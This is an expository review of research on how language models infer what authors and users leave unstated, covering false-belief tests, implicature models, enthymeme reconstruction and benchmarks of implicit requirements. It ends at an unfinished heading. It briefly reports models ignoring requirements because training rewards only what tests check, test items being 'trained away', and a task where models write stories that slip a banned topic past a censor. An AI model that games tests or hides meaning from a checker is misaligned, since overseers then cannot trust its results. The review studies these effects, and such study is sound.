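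The wording of the question can produce such a gap by itself. In Trott and colleagues' passages, both models and people were more likely to name the original hiding place after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the", plausibly because people often write "she thinks" when they doubt that she is right. The original place is the correct answer in a false-belief story, so a test containing only such stories would make models look better at stating beliefs than at predicting behaviour. In a true-belief story, the same bias leads to errors. Unlike whether the character saw the move, the choice of verb affected people about as much as the average model, so language statistics could be enough to explain its effect.

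*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) compared the two abilities more directly by giving models the same problems in two forms. In the acting form, the model has to move people and objects to reach a goal, such as having the laptop in reception and Olivia in the cafeteria while she believes the laptop is in the break room. One solution is to put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. In the question form, the model reads a story in which such events have happened and answers questions about where everything is and what Olivia believes. It has to answer every question correctly to pass.

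The 600 tasks were set in five places, including a hospital and a hotel. The table gives pass rates for four of the six models on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. The other two models, which were older and smaller, almost never succeeded at acting.

| Model | Answers the questions | Brings about the beliefs | Does both on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 30% |
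| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 63% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the four models at answering questions and the worst at acting. For every model except GPT-5, question-and-answer tests would greatly exaggerate how well the model uses what it can state. GPT-5's ability to answer questions about a problem barely predicted whether it could solve that problem by acting. It passed both forms on 63% of tasks, close to the roughly 61% expected if its successes at the two were unrelated. Slater and colleagues could not explain this, though they suggest that a model trained heavily to act may handle tasks better in that form.

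The 40 human participants brought about the required beliefs in roughly 55% of the false-belief tasks, fewer than GPT-5. They used a drag-and-drop display instead of text, and each had first passed two practice tasks. However, people's pass rate varied less between the five settings, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points compared with about four for GPT-5. Moving the same problem from a hotel to a wedding reception should make no difference. The characters in the tasks were much simpler than real people, since they went wherever the model sent them and believed only what they had observed.

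### Predicting people and adapting to them

Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken for language models. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, which is tracking or predicting another person's mind and behaviour, from *functional* theory of mind, which is using correct inferences about that person to make sensible decisions. A shopkeeper who correctly predicts that a customer will haggle, but still opens with the lowest price she can accept, shows only the literal kind. False-belief stories test only the literal kind, because the reader has no decision to make.

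Games can test both. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played an employee who chose in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an algorithm played an employer who chose whether to inspect. The algorithm tracked the employee's choices and allowed for how its own choices affected the employee's expectations. The employee does best by anticipating the employer.

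With an ordinary prompt, DeepSeek's chat model shirked in nearly every round and averaged 18.0 cents per round. When prompted to predict the employer's move before each choice, it averaged 25.1 cents, but its predictions were no better than chance. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 14.2 to 22.4 cents, although its predictions were worse than chance. Only GPT-4.1, which rose from 18.5 to 27.8 cents, predicted the employer's moves better than chance. The new prompt probably helped DeepSeek and Gemini mainly by making them vary their choices, since an employer that tracks behaviour can easily exploit an employee who always shirks. Across all the groups, those that switched more often also earned more. A better score in a game like this therefore doesn't by itself show that the player better understands what the opponent is thinking.

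The researchers also used a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent reasoned at one of three depths. The simplest opponent did not consider what the player was thinking, and the most sophisticated took into account the player's reasoning about the opponent. The best strategy is to think exactly one step further than the opponent. GPT-5 outscored people against all three opponents. When the researchers fitted a mathematical model to the choices, GPT-5 appeared to stay one step ahead of all three, whereas people clearly did so only against the simplest. But some of GPT-5's advantage may come from better access to the evidence, because its prompt listed the last ten rounds, while people had no record of earlier rounds. People also had only three seconds to choose, while GPT-5 had no time limit.

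Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, a title that refers to the best-known false-belief task, removed the history altogether. Their game uses Schelling points, choices that people can converge on without communicating because each expects the other to find them obvious. Two copies of the same model play together once. One plays a tailor and the other a surgeon, and they win if they choose the same word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what each knows about the other:

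- If each knows the other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which suits both.
- If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon doesn't know about the tailor, they should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and the tailor has to allow for that.
- If neither knows the other's profession, the researchers expect "bicycle", because it has nothing to do with either job.

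Fourteen models each played 90 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on the expected word in nearly all the games where both players knew or only one did. Most of the other models did so in less than half of the games where both knew, and in about 20–30% of those where only one did. When neither knew, most models succeeded in 10–30% of games if the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew, and almost never otherwise. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction. A common mistake was to pick the word for one's own profession, as if the other player would think of it too. In many failed games, the model's written reasoning correctly described what both players knew but the model still chose badly, which is the gap between literal and functional theory of mind that Riemer and colleagues described.

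The expected answers are questionable, though. Someone who sees "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" together might reasonably choose "stitches" because it links the other two, even without knowing who the other player is. No people have played the game, so nobody knows whether they would choose "bicycle". Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated the ten scenarios, so the expected answers may fit its associations between words and professions better than those of other models.

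### What a test should measure

Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. A model might match people's behaviour, attributing the same beliefs to the same characters, or it might match the computation people use to work out those beliefs. In their analogy, a machine that looks up products in a table gives the same answers as someone who can multiply, until it is given a pair of numbers that isn't in the table. On this view, Kosinski and Ullman could both be right, since Kosinski's results concern behaviour and Ullman's transparent bag test was meant to probe computation.

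A model can match people's behaviour for reasons that have little to do with belief. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may say that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually kept there. Companies may also train their models on stories that earlier versions got wrong, which Hu and colleagues call "training away" a test. The model would then pass those stories without understanding belief any better. Hu and colleagues recommend testing models that stay fixed and, ideally, are open to inspection.

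Harder stories expose some of these shortcuts, but they are also longer, have more characters and require more knowledge about things like plastic. This makes a failure difficult to interpret. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state what else each task demands, test those demands separately, and measure how well people do instead of assuming they would be perfect.

Hu and colleagues think that theory-of-mind tests should ultimately examine computation, but psychologists don't agree on what computation people use. People might use inverse planning, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or respond directly to visible cues. Hu and colleagues don't choose between these. One of the tests they recommend, AGENT, checks whether a model can apply a principle in a new situation. For example, the model might learn from scenes in which someone saves effort by crossing a bridge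 instead of walking round a pit, and then have to interpret a scene in which someone goes through a hole in a barrier. AGENT still tests behaviour, but memorised answers are much less useful in it.

Sohail and colleagues' work-or-shirk game shows that players can earn similar scores while playing differently. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, and the same formula, of those the researchers tried, best described both. In simulations of new games, that formula came close to how often people switched between working and shirking (48% of rounds simulated, 46% actual), but it was well below GPT-5's rate (43% simulated, 53% actual).

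A correct guess about what the clinic manager believes is useful however the model arrived at it. But how the model arrived at it affects whether it will guess correctly about the next memo, which will come from a different manager with a different problem.

### From characters to authors

A false-belief story contains nearly all the facts that determine what the character believes. To turn the clinic memo into one, a researcher would write that the manager went on leave, that reception staff began giving empty slots to walk-in patients while she was away, and that nobody told her. By keeping track of who knew what, a model could then work out that she overestimates the cost of missed appointments. The memo gives only her figure of £40,000. Its reader has to think of walk-in patients unprompted and then judge whether the manager knew about them, with no description of her or of what she has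 seen and heard.

The test question also signals that someone's beliefs matter, and the story about David narrows the answer to two places. A person who asks a model to tidy up a memo gives it neither hint. Hu and colleagues point out that people attribute mental states to others without being asked, while models often need to be prompted. A model that passes has shown that it can infer what a person believes from what she has seen. With an author, the model must first work out what she has seen and notice that something is missing, which is most of the difficulty. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a model can infer what authors leave out.

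A model that fails a theory-of-mind test may still be able to infer what an author believes. The small network that Andreas trained on his toy encyclopedia could identify what type of author had written an article, although it had never seen a story and could not have attempted a false-belief task. A larger model can learn that managers who propose reminders tend to think patients forget, even if it loses track of which character was in which room in a false-belief story.

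Some failures may come from paying attention to the author. In one story that Hu and colleagues discuss, a hard drive of audio files is "confusingly" labeled "video files". An engineer reads the label after her boss tells her to ignore it. The right answer is that she believes the drive contains audio. But a writer who calls a label confusing seems to be preparing the reader for someone to be confused, and a model that picks up on this may answer "video" and fail.

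## Recovering implied meanings and missing premises

Authors expect readers to work out some of what they leave unsaid. Someone who hints at something chooses words that let the reader infer it, so hints should be among the easiest kinds of unstated content for a model to infer. The clinic manager's belief that patients forget their appointments is harder to infer, because she may never have considered whether her readers would notice it.

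### Hints and things taken for granted

*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) gives the example of Betsy, who went to a talent show. When a friend asks how Alex's performance was, she replies, "Alex sang a song." She probably means that it was dull, though she doesn't say so. Linguists call this an *implicature*, something a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of the words.

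A *presupposition* is something an utterance takes for granted. "The clinic has stopped charging for missed visits" presupposes that the clinic used to charge for them. Presuppositions usually survive denial, so "The clinic hasn't stopped charging" also presupposes that it used to charge. Implicatures are easier to withdraw. Betsy could add "and it was wonderful" without contradicting herself. Particular words, such as "stopped", often trigger presuppositions, whereas Betsy's implicature depends on what her friend asked.

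Grice explained implicatures by proposing that listeners assume speakers are cooperating. According to his maxims, listeners expect speakers to give enough information but not too much, say only what they have reason to believe, stay relevant, and be brief and clear. When a speaker obviously breaks a maxim, the listener looks for a reason. Betsy's reply, "Alex sang a song", gives too little information. If she had replied instead that Danny's performance was excellent, the irrelevance would suggest that she didn't want to talk about Alex's. If she had said that Alex "produced a series of sounds corresponding roughly to the score of an aria", her long-windedness would suggest that the singing was bad.

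### Reasoning from what the speaker could have said

Betsy's reply is disappointing because she could just as easily have said "Alex was great". The *rational speech act* model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, puts this kind of reasoning into formulas. It starts with an imaginary listener who takes words literally (L₀). A speaker (S) chooses words with that listener in mind, and the actual listener (L) works backwards from the speaker's choice:

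L₀(m | u) ∝ true(u, m) × P(m)

S(u | m) ∝ (L₀(m | u) × e^(−cost(u)))^α

L(m | u) ∝ S(u | m) × P(m)

Here u is the utterance, m is a possible meaning, and P(m) is how likely that meaning seemed before the utterance. true(u, m) is 1 if the utterance is true under that meaning and 0 otherwise. The cost is the effort of saying the utterance, and α sets how reliably the speaker picks the best one. The last line is the inverse-planning formula, with utterances as the actions and meanings as the goals.

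Suppose a receptionist says, "Some patients got the reminder." Either all of them did or only some did, and the two seem equally likely beforehand. She could have said "some" or "all", neither costs any effort, and α is 1. A literal listener who hears "some" gives each possibility a probability of one half, since "some" is true in both cases. "All" would leave no doubt. A receptionist who knows that everyone got the reminder therefore gives "some" a weight of 1/2 and "all" a weight of 1, so she says "some" a third of the time. One who knows that only some patients got it has to say "some". The listener can now calculate

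L(only some | "some") = 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

With a more reliable speaker, at α = 4, this rises to about 0.94.

Now suppose the receptionist could also say "only some". If that phrase takes no more effort than the others, a receptionist who knows that some patients missed out will say plain "some" a third of the time, as often as one who knows that none did. The probability that some missed out then falls back to 0.5. If the extra word makes the phrase a quarter as attractive, the probability is about 0.67. The implicature therefore depends on what else the listener thinks the speaker might have said, and the formulas do not provide these alternatives. Researchers often write them by hand, which is practical for "some" and "all" but not for a memo.

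### Letting a language model list the alternatives

In SAGE, a framework by Tsvilodub and colleagues, a language model proposes alternative meanings or wordings, further calls to a model evaluate them, and fixed rules choose between them.

One test compared plain and roundabout descriptions. "Black Bart killed the sheriff" suggests an ordinary killing, whereas "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests that something unusual happened. The system has to choose between a typical and an atypical account of events. For each account, a language model writes three ways people would normally describe it. If one of these is simpler than what the speaker said, the system rules that account out, because a speaker who meant it would have used the simpler words. It then picks the more likely of the remaining accounts. Across 15 short stories, the system chose correctly about 80% of the time for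 both plain and roundabout wording. When the researchers asked the same language model, GPT-3.5, for the answer directly, it was almost always right about the plain wording and almost always wrong about the roundabout wording.

Another test covered a wider range of hints, including Betsy's. The system checked each reply against Grice's maxims, picked the violation that seemed most plausible, and generated four interpretations that might explain it. It then chose whichever of four answers those interpretations best supported. On average, this was more accurate than asking a language model directly and matched the pattern of people's answers more closely. Most of the improvement came from two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, and not from GPT-4o.

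The maxims may not have contributed much. The system flagged almost all of them as broken, far more than people did, and a version that generated interpretations without checking any maxims also beat direct questioning. People rated the generated interpretations about as natural as ones the researchers had written. Tsvilodub and colleagues tentatively suggest that a good supply of possible interpretations may be enough. However, Betsy is fictional, so the "correct" answer is whatever the researchers decided she meant.

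### One question in several situations

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tested whether models notice how a situation changes what a question implies. If a father sternly asks his daughter, who is playing a video game, "Have you done your homework?", he is telling her to stop playing. If a panicked student asks her classmates the same question, she is admitting that she hasn't done hers. A model therefore can't succeed by learning what the question usually implies.

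Arai and Ren tested whether models can infer the purpose of a question, such as scolding, offering or apologising, from the situation in which it is asked. They used GPT-4o to expand 30 handwritten questions into 300 and to write situations in which each question would serve different purposes. Each test item gives one situation and five interpretations, and the wrong ones would fit the same question in other situations. Arai and Ren kept the 819 items on which at least four of five annotators agreed, and tested twelve models on 400 difficult ones. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 65%. GPT-5 and GPT-4o both scored 62%, and people averaged 88%. The paper's introduction gives different figures, with GPT-4o as the best model at 76% and people at 89%.

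Arai and Ren's selection of items explains some of this gap. They required four of five annotators to agree, which practically guarantees a high human average, and one reason they classed an item as difficult was that models tended to disagree with the annotators. The errors still show that models often read too much into a detail. In one item, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but models chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Prompts that guided a model through the question, the situation and the speaker's aim helped the smaller models most, with GPT-5 nano rising from 41% to 73% on the full set of items.

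Arai and Ren treated the annotators' consensus as the right answer. On the difficult items, the consensus matched the meaning GPT-4o had written the situation to convey only 27% of the time. A model that recovered the writer's meaning every time would therefore have been marked wrong on nearly three-quarters of them. This method can reasonably test whether models read as people do, but not whether they recover what a writer meant.

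### Meanings that only some readers should get

In *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) recorded the intended meaning of each story before anyone read it. They had language models write allegories of 27 historical events without naming the events, places or people involved. Six models then interpreted the stories, and an interpretation counted as correct if it identified the event.

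The table shows how often three of the models succeeded. The "deep reader" had no instruction to look for history, while the "historian" did.

| Model | Deep reader | Deep reader, given an author's name | Historian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 57% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 51% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 32% | 63% |

GPT-5 could usually identify the event when it knew to look for one, but more than half the time it didn't think to look.

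Ahuja and colleagues chose invented author names to suit the event, so a story about Indian history had an author with a typical Indian name. A name adds context, which can make more correct guesses possible. But these names always matched the event, whereas a real author with an Indian name might be writing about Napoleon.

The same study tested whether models can write hints. In a game modelled on *Dixit*, a player describes a picture and scores only if some of the other players, but not all, can identify it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's clues were obvious to everyone 59% of the time, and GPT-5's 75%. When two players knew they had read the same stories, the strongest models gave 30–50% fewer obvious clues. When nobody told the players they had read the same stories, Gemini still referred to the stories in 83% of its clues, but its written reasoning showed awareness of the shared knowledge only 5%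 of the time.

In a harder task, models had to write stories whose banned topic a critic would recognise but a censor would miss. Language models played both the critic and the censor. GPT-5 did best, succeeding an average of 2.2 times in at most ten attempts. If models generally hint this plainly, their allegories may be easier to interpret than those written by people. The researchers did not aim for very subtle stories or give people the tests for comparison.

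### Several ways to complete the same argument

An *enthymeme* is an argument with a premise or conclusion left out. The clinic memo is one, because it doesn't explain why reminders would help. The manager believes that patients forget, but other beliefs would complete her argument equally well:

- Patients know they can't come but don't bother to cancel. A message would prompt them to, and the clinic could give the slot to someone else.
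- Patients think that nobody notices when they stay away. A message would show them that the clinic is keeping track.

The choice affects what the clinic's messages should say. Forgetful patients need the date and time, while patients who don't bother to cancel need an easy way to do it.

Logic can't settle which premise is hers. Let m stand for "missed appointments cost the clinic £40,000" and r for "the clinic should send reminders". On its own, m does not entail r, meaning that m could be true and r false. Adding the premise "if m, then r" closes the gap:

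{m, m → r} ⊢ r,

where ⊢ means "entails". This completes the argument without mentioning patients at all. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, note that the same trick works for any argument whatsoever, so validity cannot distinguish a faithful reconstruction from an empty one.

### An early success that came from cue words

In 2018, Ivan Habernal and colleagues released a test of missing premises called the argument reasoning comprehension task. Each of its 1,970 items has a stated premise, a claim and two candidate premises, only one of which supports the claim. In one item, someone says they look forward to reading comments and claims that comment sections have not failed. The correct candidate is that comment sections are "a welcome distraction from my work", and the incorrect one is that they "always distract me from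 my work".

BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 77% on this task, only a few points below untrained people. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao showed that the score came from cue words. Words such as "not" appeared at different rates in the right and wrong candidates, so BERT could often pick the right one without following the argument. When Niven and Kao made the cues useless by adding a copy of each item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, BERT's accuracy fell to about chance. Far more capable models have since replaced BERT, but the result shows why researchers need to check for such cues when a model scores high on a two-way choice.

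### Generating premises and testing them with logic

Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, have a language model write the missing premises and then check whether the claim follows. Their system works as follows:

1. DeepSeek V3.2, a language model, reads the premise and the claim. It writes one, two or three short statements that lead from one to the other. It also writes an unhelpful chain, which leads to a neutral or opposite conclusion.
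2. A parser turns each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, and a translator turns the graph into logic. "The boy does not want to go" becomes arg0(want, boy) ∧ ¬(arg1(want, go) ∧ arg0(go, boy)). Here arg0 marks who does something, arg1 marks the object of the action, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".
3. Sentences rarely use exactly the same words, so another program compares the parts of the formulas for similarity. "Tiger walk" and "tiger move" score 0.85, above a threshold of 0.6, so both become x₁. A second check looks for contradictions. "Tiger sleep" conflicts with "tiger walk", so it becomes ¬x₁.
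4. A solver checks whether the premises could be true and the claim false. "A tiger is walking in the cage" becomes x₁ ∧ x₂, and "A tiger is moving" becomes x₁. The premises cannot hold together with ¬x₁, so the claim follows.

Feng and Hunter tried this on 250 arguments from Habernal's test and on 250 short stories in which the missing piece explains how one event led to another. The table shows how often the solver found that the claim, or the later event, followed.

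| Added premises | Arguments | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 49.6% |
| The dataset's own correct premise | 29.2% | 52.0% |
| One generated statement | 48.0% | 62.4% |
| Three generated statements | 56.0% | 71.6% |

The first row shows how loose the matching is. The solver accepted more than a quarter of the arguments and half the stories without their missing premises, when it should have rejected them. In the second row, adding the premises that people chose as the right ones hardly changed the result. The generated statements may do better because they spell out more of the steps, or because each gives the program more phrases to match with the claim. DeepSeek had seen the claim when it wrote them, although its instructions told it not to repeat it. Either way, the solver accepts more when the steps are explicit, and people leave premises out because they don't want to be that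 explicit.

A follow-up paper, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026), used pairs of statements from 112 short argumentative texts. The system had to decide whether one statement supported the other, attacked it or did neither. Its accuracy rose from about 43% with no added premises to about 56% with four (guessing would give 33%). But the researchers had DeepSeek write the premises after telling it whether the relation was support or attack, and they generated none for unrelated pairs. The premises could therefore have revealed the answer.

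In one example, a valid chain of reasoning strays far from what the author probably thought. The text argues that landfills are a bad way to handle rubbish because they smell. DeepSeek's chain runs from the smell to poor decomposition, harmful gases, air pollution, damage to health and inadequate waste management, but the author may just have meant that nobody likes the smell.

### What people read into political tweets

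If people agreed on what was missing from an argument, that would be some evidence of what its author meant. Pastor and Oostdijk studied this with 1,482 tweets about covid and immigration. At least three annotators read each tweet, and two validators then reviewed their answers. Annotators who found an enthymeme, an argument with a part left unstated, had to write out the missing part. Their addition had to make the argument valid and fit a recognisable pattern of reasoning. In one such pattern, a claim is taken to be true because the person making it is in a position to know about the subject. Requiring a pattern limits what annotators can add, while requiring validity only checks that no step is missing.

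A majority of annotators judged that 502 of the tweets contained an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion, and 87.5% of those left out a premise rather than a conclusion. Agreement on whether anything was missing was moderate, at 0.516 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement varied widely between batches, mainly because different people annotated them.

Annotators also disagreed about what was missing. One tweet expressed outrage at the use of false data to recommend covid vaccines for children. The first annotator supplied the premise that such conduct is outrageous and calls for action. The second supplied a much stronger one, that manipulating data while suppressing research serves an agenda of control. The third found nothing missing. Some of the disagreement came from fatigue, since annotators found it exhausting to work more than two hours a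 day. But Pastor and Oostdijk argue that much of it was genuine, because tweets often have more than one reasonable reading.

Even a reconstruction that everyone accepts can be wrong. The annotation guidelines give the example of a woman who refuses a covid vaccine because she wants to have babies one day. The expected premise is that vaccines cause infertility, but she might instead think that the vaccine hasn't been tested for long enough, which calls for a different answer. Attributing the stronger claim about infertility to her risks creating a straw man.

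It can also be hard to tell why a writer left out a premise. The writer may have thought it too obvious to mention, or may have expected readers to reject it if they saw it. Pastor and Oostdijk cite a study of Italian campaign slogans from 2006, in which voters mostly let doubtful claims pass when the slogans implied them, but objected when pilot versions stated them outright.

The researchers also trained classifiers to detect enthymemes. The best one was trained on probabilities that preserved the annotators' disagreements, and it found 71% of the enthymemes among 149 new tweets. The same model trained on majority votes found 61%. Neither classifier is designed to identify the missing part.

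### Which studies can identify the author's own premise

Without a record of what an author had in mind, a study can't distinguish the premise the author held from one that merely fits. Feng and Hunter's solver accepts any premises that make the claim follow. Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators had only the tweets, not the surrounding conversations, and nobody asked the people who posted them what they meant. In Habernal's test, crowd workers rather than the original arguers wrote the missing premises.

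Only one of the experiments on hints, by Ahuja and colleagues, scores answers against a recorded intention, and its writers were language models. Creanga and Dinu's classroom experiment did this with people, who wrote down a question before they wrote the text that answered it. Researchers could study enthymemes in the same way, by asking people for their reasons before they write an argument. Requests can also be checked afterwards, because the person who made the request can say whether the result is what she wanted.

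## Inferring requirements that people do not state

Someone who asks for help usually says what result she wants, but not which ways of getting it would upset her. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, give the example of a user who tells an assistant, "Delete old documents to free up space." Deleting the largest old files would free the most space, but the user presumably wants to keep anything that belongs to a current project or has no backup.

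The request states its goal but not what the user is unwilling to lose to save space. Inverse planning, which infers goals from actions, would therefore add little. Nobody could list everything they want to keep, and people rarely try because they expect any competent helper to know. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) connects this to Grice's idea that speakers say only as much as the listener needs, and compares it to the way customers never mention features they take for granted, such as the brakes on a car.

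These requirements differ from hints because people may not be aware of them. Betsy meant her friend to work out that Alex's performance was dull, but the user with the full disk may never have thought about backups. She might realize she cared about them only after losing a file. The best way to check a guess about her requirements is therefore to consider whether she would object to the result.

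### Hidden constraints on a simulated phone

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter work at Labelbox, a company that sells data for training and testing models. They built 205 scenarios in which an agent (a model that can take actions as well as write) operates a simulated iPhone. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The phone sends different sound to each ear and plays the right side much louder, so the agent also has to combine the two channels, centre the balance and restart the podcast, which pauses when the settings change. It can discover all this by inspecting the phone, but it can't ask the user anything.

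The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. GPT-5 did so in 44.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 39.5%. On average, GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the requirements in a scenario. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures. In one pattern they found, agents acted on what they saw at the start without checking the calendar or the accessibility settings.

The researchers selected scenarios for difficulty, so the 48.3% doesn't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. An automated process revised each draft scenario until a model failed it or the process reached its limit. The researchers then kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed and at least one other met every requirement. Each success shows that an agent could discover that scenario's requirements. All three companies whose models the researchers used for this selection have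 since released newer ones.

### Missed needs in everyday work

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested some of those newer models on the live web with 77 tasks, such as comparing products and planning trips. It ran 23 configurations, each combining a model with the software that operates it. A run passed if it scored at least 85% overall and no part of the work scored below 3 out of 5. Only 32.3% of all runs passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the highest pass rate, at 54.55%.

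At least three curators worked on each task and had to agree at every step. They listed the requirements in the request, then added those that a user would reasonably expect but not state. Someone moving from Florida to Minnesota, for example, would need advice on preparing for cold weather. They tried their criteria on pilot results and revised them until valid alternatives passed and known failures were penalised.

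Requiring a consensus removes one curator's quirks, but it can't show what a particular user wanted. For example, a Floridian who grew up in Minnesota may need no advice about coats. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure unexpressed preferences.

They also analysed why work lost marks. The table shows the number of deductions for missed needs per 100 components. A component is one part of the work, such as a table, and a deduction is any score below 5.

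| What went wrong | Four high-scoring configurations | Six low-cost configurations |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not look into the need | 7.5 | 12.6 |
| The agent looked into it but did not report it properly | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| All missed needs | 16.5 | 22.3 |

In one task, a user planned to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it to visitors, and asked for a quick check of the market. If local rules forbid short-term rentals of whole homes, the plan fails however good the market is. GPT-6 Sol wrote that the property must be legally eligible but did not check the rules.

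Another user wanted employment figures for machine learning engineers, using software developers as a stand-in. GPT-6.1 Sol found that the official figures count software developers together with testers, but left this out of its table and summary, even though it affects how to read the figures.

The high-scoring configurations looked into more needs than the cheap ones but were barely better at reporting what they found. However, a model that did not report a finding may not have recognised the need. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol may have read that the figures include testers without realising that this mattered to the user.

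Missed needs made up about 29% of deductions in both groups. Most other deductions were for faults such as claims that went beyond their sources, so the 54.55% only partly measures how well agents infer requirements. The split between the two kinds of missed need also depends on how another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, labelled the deductions. Its labels matched human ones in 92 of 100 cases, but the researchers had used the same 100 cases to define the categories.

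### Implicit or merely ambiguous?

If an agent misses something that the request never mentioned, the request may be at fault. Programming tasks show how hard it is to tell whether it is. Developers of coding benchmarks usually count a program as correct if it passes a fixed set of tests. Yao and colleagues had a model write further tests based on the task description, and kept only those that a reference solution passed. Of 4,487 solutions that had passed the official tests, 34.4% violated at least one requirement.

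One task requires a program to write its output to a named file when it receives an entry such as "csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv". File names can contain colons, which the reference solution handles but many models' solutions don't. The task description doesn't mention this case, and no official test checks it. The task's author may have expected any competent programmer to think of it, or may have written an incomplete description.

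Yao and colleagues settle such cases by majority. A model "skips" an unstated requirement if most of its otherwise passing solutions fail the test for that requirement. If more than half of the models skip the requirement, they call the description ambiguous and don't penalise any model. Otherwise, they treat the requirement as implicit and count the failing solutions as wrong.

Suppose four of six models skip the colon requirement, so the description counts as ambiguous. If a new version of one of those four handles colons, only half the models still skip the requirement, and their solutions now count as wrong, even though the task description hasn't changed.

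Yao and colleagues warn that models may skip a requirement for reasons other than ambiguity. They may recognise it but ignore it because training rewards only what the tests check, or they may all misread the task in the same way. The rule is therefore unsuitable for testing whether models infer what people omit, since it would excuse them for overlooking a requirement that most of them overlook. The EverydayBench curators could treat the Asheville rental rules as a requirement even if every model overlooked them, but their method also relies on people other than the one who made the request.

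### Needing the user to spell it out

An agent that misses a requirement can still do good work if the user points it out. *π-BENCH* (2026) therefore scores finished work separately from how much the agent worked out for itself. It simulates five users, including a law trainee and a pharmacist, each with 20 tasks that share files and history. A task begins with a short request and some hidden requirements. The agent gets credit for each one that it meets without being told or draws out with a well-aimed question. If it does neither, the simulated user eventually supplies the requirement, and the agent gets no credit:

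proactivity = (requirements met unprompted + requirements drawn out by a question) / all hidden requirements.

A separate completeness score measures whether the final work contains everything it should. Kimi K2.5 scored 61.6% for completeness and 43.1% for proactivity, so it often did the work adequately after the user had spelled out what she wanted. GPT-5.4 scored 65.6% and 67.0%. The gap between the two measures was largest when agents prepared legal matters for someone else to take over, with average scores of 84.1% for completeness and 38.1% for proactivity. Agents could draft the document but left the user to raise missing materials and follow-up actions.

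When the researchers removed the earlier conversations that a later task depended on, three models' proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 percentage points and their completeness by 2.5. This fits Cheng and Cotterell's account, since those conversations are evidence about the particular user.

GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity score, but it also simulated the users and graded the open-ended work. Experts and other models audited the judgements and disagreed with fewer than 4% of them. A more basic limitation is that agents get as much credit for asking about a requirement as for meeting it unprompted. An agent that asked a precise question about every hidden requirement would score 100%, even if the user found the questions tedious.

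### Looking before answering

Instead of asking the user, an agent can look for evidence of what she needs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, built a system that does this in a simulated town with five characters. When a user asks "Where is Lin Wei?", she may really want to know whether Lin Wei is free to talk. Lin Wei's location is public, but the agent has to look up whether she is busy. The system works in three steps:

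1. A language model lists the needs that might lie behind the question and scores how far they go beyond its literal meaning, from 0 to 1.
2. A fixed table converts the score into a maximum number of lookups. A score below 0.2 allows none, and a score of 0.6 allows three.
3. The agent looks things up until it has enough information or reaches the maximum, and then answers.

On 100 questions, AURA scored 0.80 out of 1 for covering the hidden need, compared with 0.73 for an agent that could look things up but skipped the first two steps. Both used GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now several generations old.

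AURA did worse on questions that didn't name anyone. For example, a user asked whether anyone was planning something for the next day that she should know about. One character was privately planning to invite another on a hike. AURA correctly judged that the question called for several lookups, but it looked up the same character every time and missed the plan. The simpler agent listed all the characters first and found the plan.

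AURA also suggests which lookups to make, and its score rose to 0.83 without these suggestions. The 0-to-1 score helped in deciding whether to look anything up, but questions with higher scores tended to benefit less from the extra step. Eight human raters judged AURA's answers less factually accurate than the simpler agent's. AURA's answers were also nearly twice as long, and Li and colleagues concede that it makes more claims with less support. They describe their table as a hand-tuned substitute for calculating each lookup's value.

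### Acting, stating or asking

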